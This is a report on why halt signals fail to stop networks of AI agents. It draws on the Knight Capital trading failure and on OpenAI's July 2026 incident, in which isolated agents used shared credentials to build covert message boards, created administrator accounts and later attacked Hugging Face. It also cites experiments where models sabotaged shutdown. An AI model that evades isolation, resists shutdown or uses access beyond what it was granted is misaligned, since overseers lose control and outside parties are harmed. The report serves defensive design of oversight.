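# Kill Switches for Networks of AI Agents: Why a Halt Signal May Not Reach Every Connected System

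## What stopping a network of agents involves

A kill switch is an emergency control that shuts down a machine or process when there is no time for the ordinary procedure. Factories and refineries have long relied on kill switches, and in 2026 legislators in the United States proposed requiring them for artificial intelligence (AI). On a single machine, the control can be one button. But many AI systems now consist of several programs that pass work to one another, run on different computers and act through other firms' services. A command that stops one program may leave the others running.

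### Agents and the links between them

An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as code, email or payment services. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a model asked to send an email produces only a request to send it, and that the email leaves only if the program that holds the account executes the request. A halt therefore does not need the model's cooperation. If an operator revokes the program's password or cuts its connection, the model's next request has no effect.

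An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task into parts and gives each part to a worker agent to carry out. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this layout as a hub with spokes, in which the orchestrator assigns the sub-tasks, collects the results and handles exceptions, while the workers generally cannot see the whole task. A worker may therefore be unable to tell that someone has called off the whole task.

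Coding tools already start workers in this way to handle sub-tasks in parallel. The arrangement was still rare elsewhere in mid-2026, when Reid and colleagues consulted firms in several industries. Organisations had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. The agents could still interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link.

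How agents are linked determines what a halt has to deal with. A message has an identifiable sender and receiver. A queue, a list of waiting tasks from which workers draw, keeps its contents after the program that filled it has stopped. Agents may also share a tool, such as a database, and so act on each other's output without exchanging messages. If they share a credential (a password or digital key), revoking it stops all of them, including any that were doing useful work. If an agent is linked to another firm's system, the first firm can stop sending, but it cannot make the other firm's agent stop acting on what it has already received.

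### Why ending one process is not enough

The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015) specifies how an industrial emergency stop must work. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must override all other functions and hold until a person resets it. The reset must not itself restart the machine. Stopping must create no additional hazard, so that a person can press the button without first weighing the consequences. Each device has a "span of control", the predetermined section of machinery that it stops.

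*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) applies the term "kill switch" to controls that rapidly interrupt an AI system's operation or restrict the activities feeding an incident, at any level from the chips to the communications software. The span of control, meaning everything a stop is meant to cover, is hard to define for a network of agents. An engineer can mark it on the drawing of a press or a conveyor, but a network of agents can change its own extent while it runs by starting new agents or handing work to outside ones. In Perez's comparison with older machinery, an escalator can stop at once, but a chemical plant must shut down in a set order, and halting one train changes what the trains behind it may safely do. Networks of agents can present all of these difficulties together, and tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent remain after a network is halted.

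In the simplest failure, an operator terminates a supervising agent, but the sub-agents it launched keep running with nobody watching them. Reid and colleagues, who describe this case, propose that the supervising agent pass the shutdown on to its sub-agents, which works only if that agent is still able to do so.

Even a single run can keep having effects after it is cancelled. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that each had a configuration in which a tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In three of the frameworks, a tool stopped cleanly when it ran as code that the system could interrupt but completed its action when it ran on a separate thread, a difference that an operator would never see. Khan used minimal test programs with no AI model in them, so his results show that the problem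 exists, but not how often it causes trouble in practice.

Faulty work also spreads from one agent to another. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran a smart-home service in which a planning agent supplied a corrupted schedule to an assistant that controlled a lamp. When they blocked the schedule before the assistant had read it, no faulty lamp commands went through. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun serving users, blocking the schedule at its source let 13 faulty commands through, as many as doing nothing. Stopping the faulty agent's whole team prevented all 13 but also shut down the assistant. A halt can thus be too narrow to work or so broad that it stops healthy activity, and the right scope changes within seconds.

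The largest recorded case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. According to Zhan and colleagues, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used shared credentials for a software repository to create a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. This ended the running agents but did not remove what allowed their successors to organise, and within two days newly started agents had built another board. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

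### The six stages of the time to halt

A halt signal is a message or change of state meant to make a system stop acting. The time to halt runs from the first sign of trouble to the last unwanted action. It has six stages: detecting the trouble, deciding to stop, sending the halt signal, receiving it, acting on it, and finishing the actions already under way.

Detection starts with the first evidence of trouble, even if no one has noticed it, and ends when a person or a monitor flags it. Deciding how to respond can take much longer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026, and that the company failed to act on several such signs before the July attack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's responders must now pause the activity unless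 they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This limits how long the decision can take, though 30 minutes is still a long time when a system acts quickly.

Sending a halt signal means finding the right control, having permission to use it and addressing every part that must stop. The signal then travels to an enforcement point, the place where the halt prevents an action, such as a gateway that refuses requests. The time this takes is the propagation delay, which Zhan and colleagues measured across three sites. In pilot runs, 99 percent of stop commands were confirmed within about a third of a second, but in the main runs, reaching 99 percent took 2.3 seconds at the busiest site. The faulty lamp commands began 7.6 seconds after the alert, so even the slow stop commands could arrive in time, though they would have been too late for a faster fault.

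An agent may keep working after a halt signal reaches it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software that runs an agent, describes a stop as a race against running tools, automatic retries, open requests for human approval and helper agents. For the stop to hold, the helper agents must also stop, no new tool may start, no new request may go to the model, and pending approval requests must lapse so that a person cannot approve an action an hour after the halt.

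The last stage deals with in-flight actions, which began before the halt arrived and have not yet taken full effect. For example, a payment instruction may have left the agent but not yet reached the bank. The stage ends when every such action has completed, failed or been cancelled. Agents pass through the stages at different speeds, and the whole network takes as long to halt as its slowest agent.

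A simple rule connects this time to the damage:

harm after the first sign ≈ rate of unwanted actions × time to halt

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) derives a formula for how many unauthorised operations an agent can perform after an authority revokes its credential. If the agent can use its copy until the credential expires, it can perform up to its speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. If the authority sends out the revocation at once, the network delay replaces the lifetime. At 100 operations per time step, the paper's simulation gave 6,000 unauthorised operations for a lifetime of 60 steps and 500 for a delay of 5 steps. The formula is built into the simulation, so these numbers illustrate it but do not test it. They do show why habits formed around human users fail with agents. A person making one request a second makes only 60 in a minute, which most firms could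 tolerate.

The rule is approximate because the rate seldom stays constant. It falls as agents stop one after another, and it can rise while faulty output is still spreading. A designer can also make the multiplication unnecessary by issuing credentials that are valid for a fixed number of operations. A faster agent then uses up its credentials sooner, without performing more operations.

### An example network

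Calculations in later sections use one invented firm that buys goods through a network of agents. The table gives the firm's numbers. Cloud regions are separate groups of data centres, and an access token is a temporary credential that a worker presents with each request.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1 |
| Worker agents | 40, with 20 in each of two cloud regions |
| Orders per worker | one of €500 every 10 seconds |
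| All workers together | 4 orders, or €2,000, a second |
| Time to complete an order | 5 seconds |
| Refresh of workers' settings | every 60 seconds |
| Lifetime of access tokens | 15 minutes |
| Tasks waiting in the queue | 300, each leading to one order |
| Recipient of the orders | a supplier's own agent |

Suppose the orchestrator misreads a stock figure, so that every order from the first sign onwards is unwanted. Each minute of the time to halt then adds 240 unwanted orders, worth €120,000. If the firm's staff used the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its responders, the workers would place 7,200 orders worth €3.6 million before anyone sent a signal. A propagation delay of 2.3 seconds would add about nine orders. The firm would probably prevent more unwanted orders by working for an hour on a faster alarm procedure than by working for a month on a faster network.

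The last stage also costs money. Four orders start every second and each takes 5 seconds, so about 20 are in progress at any moment. Unless someone cancels them, these orders, worth €10,000 in total, will still go through after every worker has stopped starting new ones.

Suppose an engineer shuts down only the orchestrator. The workers continue to draw on the queue, which holds 75 seconds of work at their combined rate, and place another 300 orders worth €150,000. The supplier's agent treats each order as genuine and may already be arranging delivery, and shutting down all 41 of the firm's own programs would not stop it.

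### Automated trading as a comparison

Much of the best evidence on stopping fast, connected programs comes from financial markets. Trading programs send orders in fractions of a second to markets linked by shared prices and participants, so a fault in one market can spread to others before anyone understands it. Regulators investigate these failures, can demand records, and publish detailed chronologies. One covers Knight Capital, an American broker whose software sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes in 2012 while the firm had no working way to stop it. There is less evidence of this kind for AI. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, there was no stop to study.

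The comparison has limits because a trading program follows rules fixed in advance and sends its orders to known venues that record each one. An agent chooses its next step as it goes and may find a route that nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did with the repository. It may also act against the halt. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs. Those set-ups were artificial, however, and resistance to shutdown was about 16 percent in a benchmark of more realistic situations.

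Stock markets and agent networks also differ in who has authority. A stock market generally has one regulator that can question both the brokers and the exchange. With agents, the developer, the firm using them and the operator of the computers can each stop only part of the network. Trading is a good guide to the practical problems of a halt, such as slow signals, outdated settings and orders already under way. It is a weaker guide to finding everything that has to stop, because a trading firm usually knows where its orders go.

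## Knight Capital's 45 minutes without a working stop, 2012

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. Knight's staff noticed soon after the market opened at 9:30, but the unwanted orders continued for about 45 minutes. The most authoritative account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the markets.

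### How a finished order kept producing trades

The program that failed was a router called SMARS. It received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading platform, split them into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. A parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each. Without a running count of the shares traded, the router can't distinguish a half-finished parent order from a complete one. In an agent network, the parent order would be the task, and the child orders would be the actions a worker takes to complete it.

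Power Peg, an old function of the router, originally counted the shares as child orders went through and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. After the move, Power Peg could no longer stop when a parent order was complete, and the SEC found that nobody had retested it. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the function.

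In July 2012, Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme to attract small investors by offering them better prices. The firm wrote new code for the scheme that was meant to replace Power Peg. To mark qualifying orders, it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if the old code was gone from every server. On any server that still had it, setting the flag to "yes" would start Power Peg instead of the new function.

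SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code on a few of them at a time, starting on 27 July, and one of its technicians missed the eighth. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake before trading began.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and rapidly sent child orders, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's order-handling system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, which should have ended the trading, but it could not stop the trading itself and did not pass the information to SMARS. A network of agents can fail in the same way if the orchestrator records a task as complete but nobody programmed it to send the message that the worker needs in order to stop.

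### The rate of damage

While processing 212 customer orders, the faulty code made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. The trades averaged about 100 shares each. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. The per-minute figures in the table are the SEC's totals divided by 45.

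| Quantity | Total | Average per minute | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions | 4 million | 89,000 | 1,480 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 8.8 million | 147,000 |
| Unwanted positions, bought and sold | $6.65 billion | $148 million | $2.5 million |
| Eventual loss | $460 million | $10.2 million | $170,000 |

The last row needs careful reading because Knight did not lose the money minute by minute. Popper (2012) explained in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that the program's own purchases had pushed up the prices of many stocks, and that the losses appeared to arise when Knight sold the overvalued shares back into the market. The size of the loss therefore depended partly on what happened after the orders stopped. Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million, then reported $461.1 million, including related costs, in its third-quarter results.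 Either figure is about 7 percent of the value of the unwanted positions.

The rate was not constant, either. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, compared that morning's volume on the New York Stock Exchange with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent above the average in the first minute and 116 percent above it by the third. The gap was widest at 9:58, when volume was about six times greater than usual. Volume then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. At a constant rate, stopping after five minutes would have prevented eight-ninths of the damage. It would probably have prevented more, because the rate was still climbing.

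Knight could undo very little of this trading. The exchange cancelled trades only in securities whose price had moved at least 30 percent from the start of trading. That was six of the 140 securities it reviewed, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. In 37 stocks, Knight's executions made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors received better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

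### Warnings and limits that could not stop the router

The first warning came at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the damage began, when an internal system started emailing a group of Knight's staff. The emails referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled", and the system had sent 97 of them by 9:30. A separate set of orders, intended for trading before the market opened, had triggered them. The halt came about two and a quarter hours after the first email, and the SEC reported no losses from the first 89 minutes. Anyone who had traced the emails to the eighth server during those 89 minutes could have prevented the whole incident.

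Knight had not designed the 97 messages as alerts, and the people who received them did not generally read them. Later writers often oversimplify this failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, refers to "automated alerts" that went untreated, which suggests that staff ignored an alarm. If staff ignore real alarms, a firm may need to train them better or reduce the number of false alarms. More discipline in answering alarms would have changed nothing at Knight, because a useful signal went to people who had no duty to act on it.

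Knight checked orders for errors at several points before they reached the router, including the interface through which customers sent them and the system that managed them inside the firm. The 212 customer orders were genuine and passed these checks. The fault arose inside the router, and Knight had no adequate control between the router and the market. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the problem, since thousands were coming out for each one that went in, but Knight had no such control. Its price cap blocked orders more than 9.5 percent away from the best price in the market. However, the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as all 212 were.

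The unwanted trades collected in the 33 Account, a holding account for several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate in the table, the unwanted positions passed $2 million in less than a second. Even at a hundredth of that rate, it would have taken them less than a minute and a half. If the limit had cut off the router and Knight had then lost the same 7 percent, the cost would have been about $140,000, plus the cost of any orders already on their way.

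That estimate assumes Knight could have enforced the limit without stopping legitimate business. The account held positions from many sources, and the SEC did not report how often it exceeded $2 million on ordinary days. Combining these positions in one account also slowed the response, because staff could see the total growing but could not quickly tell where the positions came from.

Senior staff were watching PMON, their main monitoring tool, when the market opened, and saw a large volume building up in the 33 Account. PMON showed positions only after trades had taken place, could not block orders, and raised no automatic alarm. It also did not display limits, so staff could recognise a breach only if they already knew the account's limit. In heavy trading, it fell behind and produced inaccurate reports.

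Knight had the technical ability to build an automatic stop for its router, SMARS. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their limits on profit and loss. But Knight had not built the equivalent for SMARS, and its reviews had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, the firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data, and it corrected only the system concerned.

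### Searching for the fault before stopping it

Knight had no automatic stop, so people had to halt the router. The New York Stock Exchange telephoned at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), but Knight's traders and their supervisors struggled to find the problem in their systems while the router kept sending orders. People briefed on the matter told Bloomberg News that the staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

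As with an industrial emergency stop, nobody needed to know what was wrong with the router, SMARS, to disconnect it. But Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. SMARS normally handled about one percent or more of all trading in American listed shares, and disconnecting it would have interrupted that business, most of which was legitimate. Without a rule agreed beforehand, somebody had to judge during the emergency whether the fault was serious enough to justify the interruption, using a monitor that was running late.

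Detection, one of the six stages of a halt, was therefore quick once the market had opened, and staff seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. This is an inference, since the SEC gave no times for the staff's individual steps. It fits a report from the time by Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that Knight employees and exchange officials had both sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers within minutes of the opening.

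### Why removing the new code made things worse

During the search, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where Knight had installed it correctly. Allspaw (2013), in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, points out that this was an ordinary response. Engineers who see trouble after an update commonly do a rollback, which means returning to the last version that worked. The new code seemed the likely cause, and the older version had run without incident until the day before.

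The old software had run safely before 1 August because no orders carried the reused flag. That day orders did carry it, and the rollback did not change them. It returned seven servers to software that still contained Power Peg, so flagged orders now started the defective function on all eight servers instead of one. If Knight's platform distributed the flagged orders evenly, the share that triggered the fault rose from an eighth to all of them. The steep climb in trading volume up to 9:58 would be consistent with that, but no published account gives the time of the rollback, and volume was already rising in the first three minutes, when staff had hardly had time to attempt it.

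A rollback is safe only if the staff have correctly identified what changed. Cutting the router's connection to the market would have worked whether the fault lay in the new code, the old code or the orders themselves. Rollbacks carry the same risk in a network of agents. An engineer may restore an older version of a worker while the queue still holds tasks written for the newer one, and the older version may carry out those tasks in unintended ways.

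### What the order establishes and what later accounts add

Writing about software, and lately about AI, often cites the incident, and some of its details have changed in the retelling. One error began with the SEC, whose press release said the router sent more than 4 million orders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of AI trading agents, repeats this. The SEC's administrative order counts more than 4 million executions and gives the number of orders only as "millions". The numbers can differ because one order may trade in several pieces or not at all. This matters for studying a halt because the order count measures the router's activity, while executions measure only the resulting trades.

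The best-known retelling, Doug Seven's *Knightmare* (2014), presents the story as a warning about installing software by hand. His technical account mostly follows the order closely, but he wrongly says the firm went bankrupt in 45 minutes. In its quarterly filing, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight acknowledged substantial doubt about whether it could continue. On 6 August it raised $400 million by selling preferred shares convertible into about 73 percent of its common stock. The company survived, but its existing shareholders lost most of their stake.

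*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from the incident than the evidence supports. The paper sets the $440 million loss equal to the probability of a failure, multiplied by 0.9 for the degree of automation and by an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million. Solving for the probability gives about 98 percent for each installation of new software. But the formula gives an expected loss, which is an average over many installations. A firm whose installations failed once in a thousand times could still lose $440 million in that one failure. The Knight case shows how bad such a failure can be but provides almost no information about how often to expect one.

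*The Knight Capital Disaster*, which relies partly on second- or third-hand accounts from insiders, gives another version. It describes ten servers instead of eight, and attributes the omission to an installation script that failed to reach a machine down for maintenance but still reported success. This is plausible, and it would explain why the technician believed the work was complete. The SEC found only that a technician did not copy the code to one of eight servers, and it did not explore the reason.

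Because of gaps like this, Allspaw, an engineer who works on large websites, argues that nobody should treat the regulator's order as an explanation of the accident. The regulator was comparing Knight's conduct with the rules. It did not ask why the technician was confident that every server had the new code, or what signs pointed the staff towards a rollback. Allspaw also warns that it is easy to judge controls inadequate once the outcome is known. He is right about the motives and reasoning of the people involved, since the regulator's order contains almost nothing about them. His argument is weaker against the findings about the systems. Whether a limit could block a trading order is a fact that does not depend on hindsight, and the rule requiring brokers to have such controls was in force before the accident.

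The record is least complete on how the orders were stopped. The SEC wrote that Knight eventually stopped sending them, but not who stopped them or how. People quoted by the Wall Street Journal said that the exchange had to call Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that somebody at the firm flipped "the kill switch" at 10:15, while Doug Seven writes that there was no kill switch. These accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because an exchange can refuse a firm's orders whatever the firm does, and a firm may be able to shut down all its trading without having a separate stop for one router. The SEC made a narrower claim than Seven, finding that Knight had no procedures for halting its router, SMARS, in response to the router's own abnormal behaviour.

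None of the accounts describes the router failing to receive or obey a stop command, so the incident is not evidence about slow or lost halt signals. Knight apparently sent no halt signal for most of the 45 minutes, because it had connected neither its monitor nor its account limit to the router and had not told staff when to disconnect the router.

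## Finding every agent and copy that must stop

Knight Capital's router ran on eight servers and could not add more by itself, so staff had a short list of places to look. But a network of agents can grow while an operator is trying to stop it, and a halt that works through a list of agents will miss any that are not on it.

### Why workers outlive their orchestrator

An orchestrator typically starts a worker by asking a cloud service to run it. The worker then runs as a separate program, with its own copy of the task and its own credentials and tool connections. It may not need the orchestrator again until it has a result to return. If the orchestrator shuts down, the worker can't return its result, but any orders or payments it makes still take effect.

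Relying on agents to stop one another can also leave some running. *When Child Inherits* (2026), an analysis of how agents start sub-agents, sets out a default rule under which the main agent may end any agent, but others with the power to end agents may end only those they started. Suppose a worker in the example network has started two helpers. If an engineer ends both the orchestrator and that worker, no remaining agent has the authority to end the helpers. The firm therefore needs a control outside the network that can end any agent in it.

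A reply to a stop request doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, both treat cancellation as a request. The reply confirms only that the other side accepted or attempted the cancellation. Anything the cancelled agent has started may also continue.

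Published guidance has been slow to address this. In February 2026 a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, released the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four co-authors (PPC Land, *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, 2026). According to a critical review, Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), the Profile recommends automatic emergency shutdown when an agent crosses a set threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards against agents that try to get round either. The review argues that "Killing the parent does not recall the children" and objects that the Profile treats shutdown as ending a single entity.

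The objection is right about how agents work, but its judgement of the Profile calls for some caution, because the review paraphrases the shutdown passages without quoting them and then recommends its author's own catalogue of 48 controls. Those controls include a stop that saves the agent's state, a quarantine, protection for messages between agents, and limits on how often an agent acts and how much it spends. The review does not mention a list of running agents, and without one an operator can't know which agents to stop or quarantine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists ending sub-agents and background tasks, as part of retiring an agent safely, among the subjects for future work.

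### The record a halt needs

Reid and colleagues recommend that a firm give every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier, linked to a named owner. An identifier shared by every copy of a model or agent type cannot distinguish between them. They also recommend logging each agent's actions and every task it delegates. These measures are mainly meant to help investigators establish responsibility after a failure. Operators need much of the same information to halt agents, but they need it within seconds, and it must describe what is running now.

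The table shows what such a record might hold for one worker in the example network.

| Item | Entry for one worker | Use in a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Worker 17, started at 09:02 | Distinguishes this copy from any replacement |
| Started by | The orchestrator | Leads from a faulty agent to its descendants |
| Has started | Two helpers, and a price check due at 14:00 | Reveals work that would begin after the halt |
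| Runs in | Second cloud region | Shows where to send the signal |
| Model version | Purchasing model, version 3 | Finds other agents that may share the fault |
| Credentials | One access token, one supplier account | Shows what the agent can still reach |
| Outside parties | The supplier's agent | Shows whom the firm must ask to stop |
| Owner | Head of purchasing | Identifies who can explain the task |

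To find every affected agent, an operator needs to know which agent started which and which model version each one runs. A bad instruction passes from an orchestrator to its descendants. A fault in a model can appear in every agent that uses it, including agents started by unrelated departments, which a search by parentage alone would miss.

The entry for where an agent runs may need to include its framework and programming language as well as its location. Khan found that code that stopped cleanly in the Python version of one framework completed its action after cancellation in the JavaScript version. An operator who knows only that worker 17 is in the second region cannot tell which behaviour to expect.

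Shared credentials make the record harder to use. If all 40 workers use the same password with the supplier, its log shows all their orders under one name, and nobody can tell from that log alone which orders came from worker 17. Reid and colleagues advise against shared credentials for this reason, and say that mature standards already provide the technology to link each agent to an accountable person.

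If every agent has exactly one parent, the record forms a tree, and an operator can find every descendant by following the branches from the orchestrator. In real networks, however, an agent may have more than one parent. Suppose worker 17 also handles returns for the customer service department. Stopping it would interrupt legitimate work, but leaving it running could let it keep using the purchasing department's authority. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing authority across several organisations, requires the operator to name the link to end. A worker then stays active if another valid chain of authority supports it.

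When a firm withdraws several links at once, its program has to consider them together. Worker 17 could keep running if either department withdrew its authority, but not if both did. A program that worked out the two withdrawals separately and combined the results would leave it running. Zhu and Wang add that a worker that keeps running must switch formally to the remaining authority, with a fresh check that this authority covers the work. Otherwise the worker could continue the purchasing task using authority granted for the returns task. In a fast-moving emergency, a firm may reasonably stop the shared worker as well and accept the interruption, but it needs the record to know what it is interrupting.

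### Why new starts must be blocked first

A halt that works through a list can fail even if the list was perfect when the operator made it, because new agents may start before the halt finishes. Suppose the example firm's orchestrator keeps 40 workers running and replaces any lost worker after five seconds, which is a common way to survive crashes. A halt program copies the list and stops one agent per second, starting with the workers and finishing with the orchestrator.

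The orchestrator replaces the first worker at second 6 and the thirty-fifth at second 40. At second 41, the program stops the orchestrator and reports that it has stopped all 41 agents on its list. By then 35 replacements are running, and none is on the list. They will finish the 300 queued tasks in about 86 seconds, so the firm gets as many unwanted orders from the queue as if it had shut down only the orchestrator.

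Ending the orchestrator first would solve this particular problem, because nothing else in the network starts workers. It would not help if the workers could start workers too. Suppose each worker starts another every 20 seconds, and each new one does the same. Even if the halt program learns of every new worker immediately, the number running changes each second by:

number running ÷ 20 − number ended per second

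With 40 workers, the network starts two new ones a second. The program makes progress only if it ends them faster than that.

| Workers ended per second | New starts allowed | New starts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 420 running after a minute | All stopped in 40 seconds |
| 2 | 40 running indefinitely | All stopped in 20 seconds |
| 4 | All stopped in 14 seconds, after ending about 55 | All stopped in 10 seconds |

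Blocking new starts lets the program finish in a predictable time; without the block, new agents may start faster than it can end them. Reid and colleagues suggest a weaker protection, a ceiling on the number of agents running at once. A ceiling of 50 would prevent the growth to 420. But each worker the program ended would make room for another, so at one a second the number would stay near 50 and the halt would never finish.

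The block has to cover everything that can start an agent, including timers, scheduled jobs, automatic retries and messages from outside that trigger a task. It also has to survive a restart of the computer that imposed it. Zhu and Wang ensure this by marking the old authority as retired in a permanent record and never reactivating it. Their method assumes that every grant of new authority passes through a point that checks this record. If a worker can start a helper by some other route, the block does not apply to that helper.

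Some new workers will already be starting when the block takes effect. For example, the halt program might list the workers in one region and then, two seconds later, those in a second. If a worker in the second region requests a new worker in the first between the two listings, the new worker starts after its region has been listed. It therefore appears on neither list, even though each list was correct when it was made. Zhu and Wang describe the same problem with messages, where one system can correctly report an empty outbox just before sending and another an empty inbox just before receiving.

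Their remedy is to number every transfer and match each one sent with an acceptance, a refusal or an expiry. A start request without any of these outcomes counts as an agent that may still appear. In the example, the program would detect the second region's request and wait for the first region to refuse it or report the new worker.

Blocking new starts does not stop work that already exists. Zhu and Wang tested this with an action that the system had scheduled before the stop. The action went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone and in the run that only blocked new authority. When they blocked new authority and made the receiving system refuse old authority, the action failed in both runs. It failed again after a restart and when an outdated process tried it. All 17 scenarios ended as the design predicted. These results support the logic of blocking new starts first and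 then stopping existing work, but the tests used no outside providers, so they do not show how well real services would carry out those steps.

### How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, describes in unusual detail an operator's attempt to stop a group of agents it had not fully identified. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a more widely used model. Times in the table are in UTC.

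| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not be stopped |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the shared software repository offline and revokes agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises a new alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping active ExploitGym runs and disabling the test |
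| 20 July | OpenAI has fully blocked new ExploitGym runs |
| 23 July | By this date, staff have reported all workloads using the research model's family shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more copy from the same family |

By 27 June, the responders had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the repository as a message board. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let the run continue, but it acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The attack on Hugging Face's production systems began two weeks later.

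Stopping only the run that triggered the alert might not have prevented the attack, because other runs would have stayed connected to the repository. Agents in those runs had been posting there since May, and many workloads used the same credential to access it. To choose a wider halt, the staff would have needed a list of every workload that could reach the repository and a reason to treat them as one network.

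OpenAI's response on 5 July focused on the repository. OpenAI preserved the old storage, built a replacement and removed the shared credential from new workloads. It then restarted the evaluations before the leaders in charge of incident response understood that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. The replacement blocked the weaknesses OpenAI had found. But some of the agents that used it ran on a model trained while the first board was running, and they built the second board the day after evaluations resumed.

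On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first action to stop the runs. During that time, agents created an administrator account on the repository. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began ending runs. Until then, any agent still running with the account's password could have used it. Responders also dealt with what the models had left in place: they removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, ended six groups of programs the models had started, and disabled 311 repositories the models had used for messages. An inventory of agents alone would not have included the accounts or the repositories.

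Responders began ending active runs and disabling the test at the same time, but they had fully blocked new runs only by 20 July. New runs could have started before the block was complete, and OpenAI does not say whether any did. Fully blocking new runs before ending any active ones would have prevented this.

The last copy was found six days after staff had reported that the model family's workloads were shut down. It was a checkpoint, a version of a model saved at one point in its training, and OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic". A search for busy systems would probably rank such a copy last, whereas a list of every stored and running version would include it however little it was used. Some training or use evidently still had to be stopped on 25 July, after the reported shutdown, but OpenAI does not explain what it was. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations by workload,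 type of agent or type of test.

### What a complete inventory leaves out

Even a perfect record of the firm's own agents does not cover what happens outside the firm. In the example, it can include the supplier's agent and the orders sent to it, but not the subcontractors that agent has since engaged. If the firm asked the supplier to stop, Zhu and Wang would classify the supplier's part as "indeterminate" until the supplier provided evidence that it had stopped. They would not count a timeout as success.

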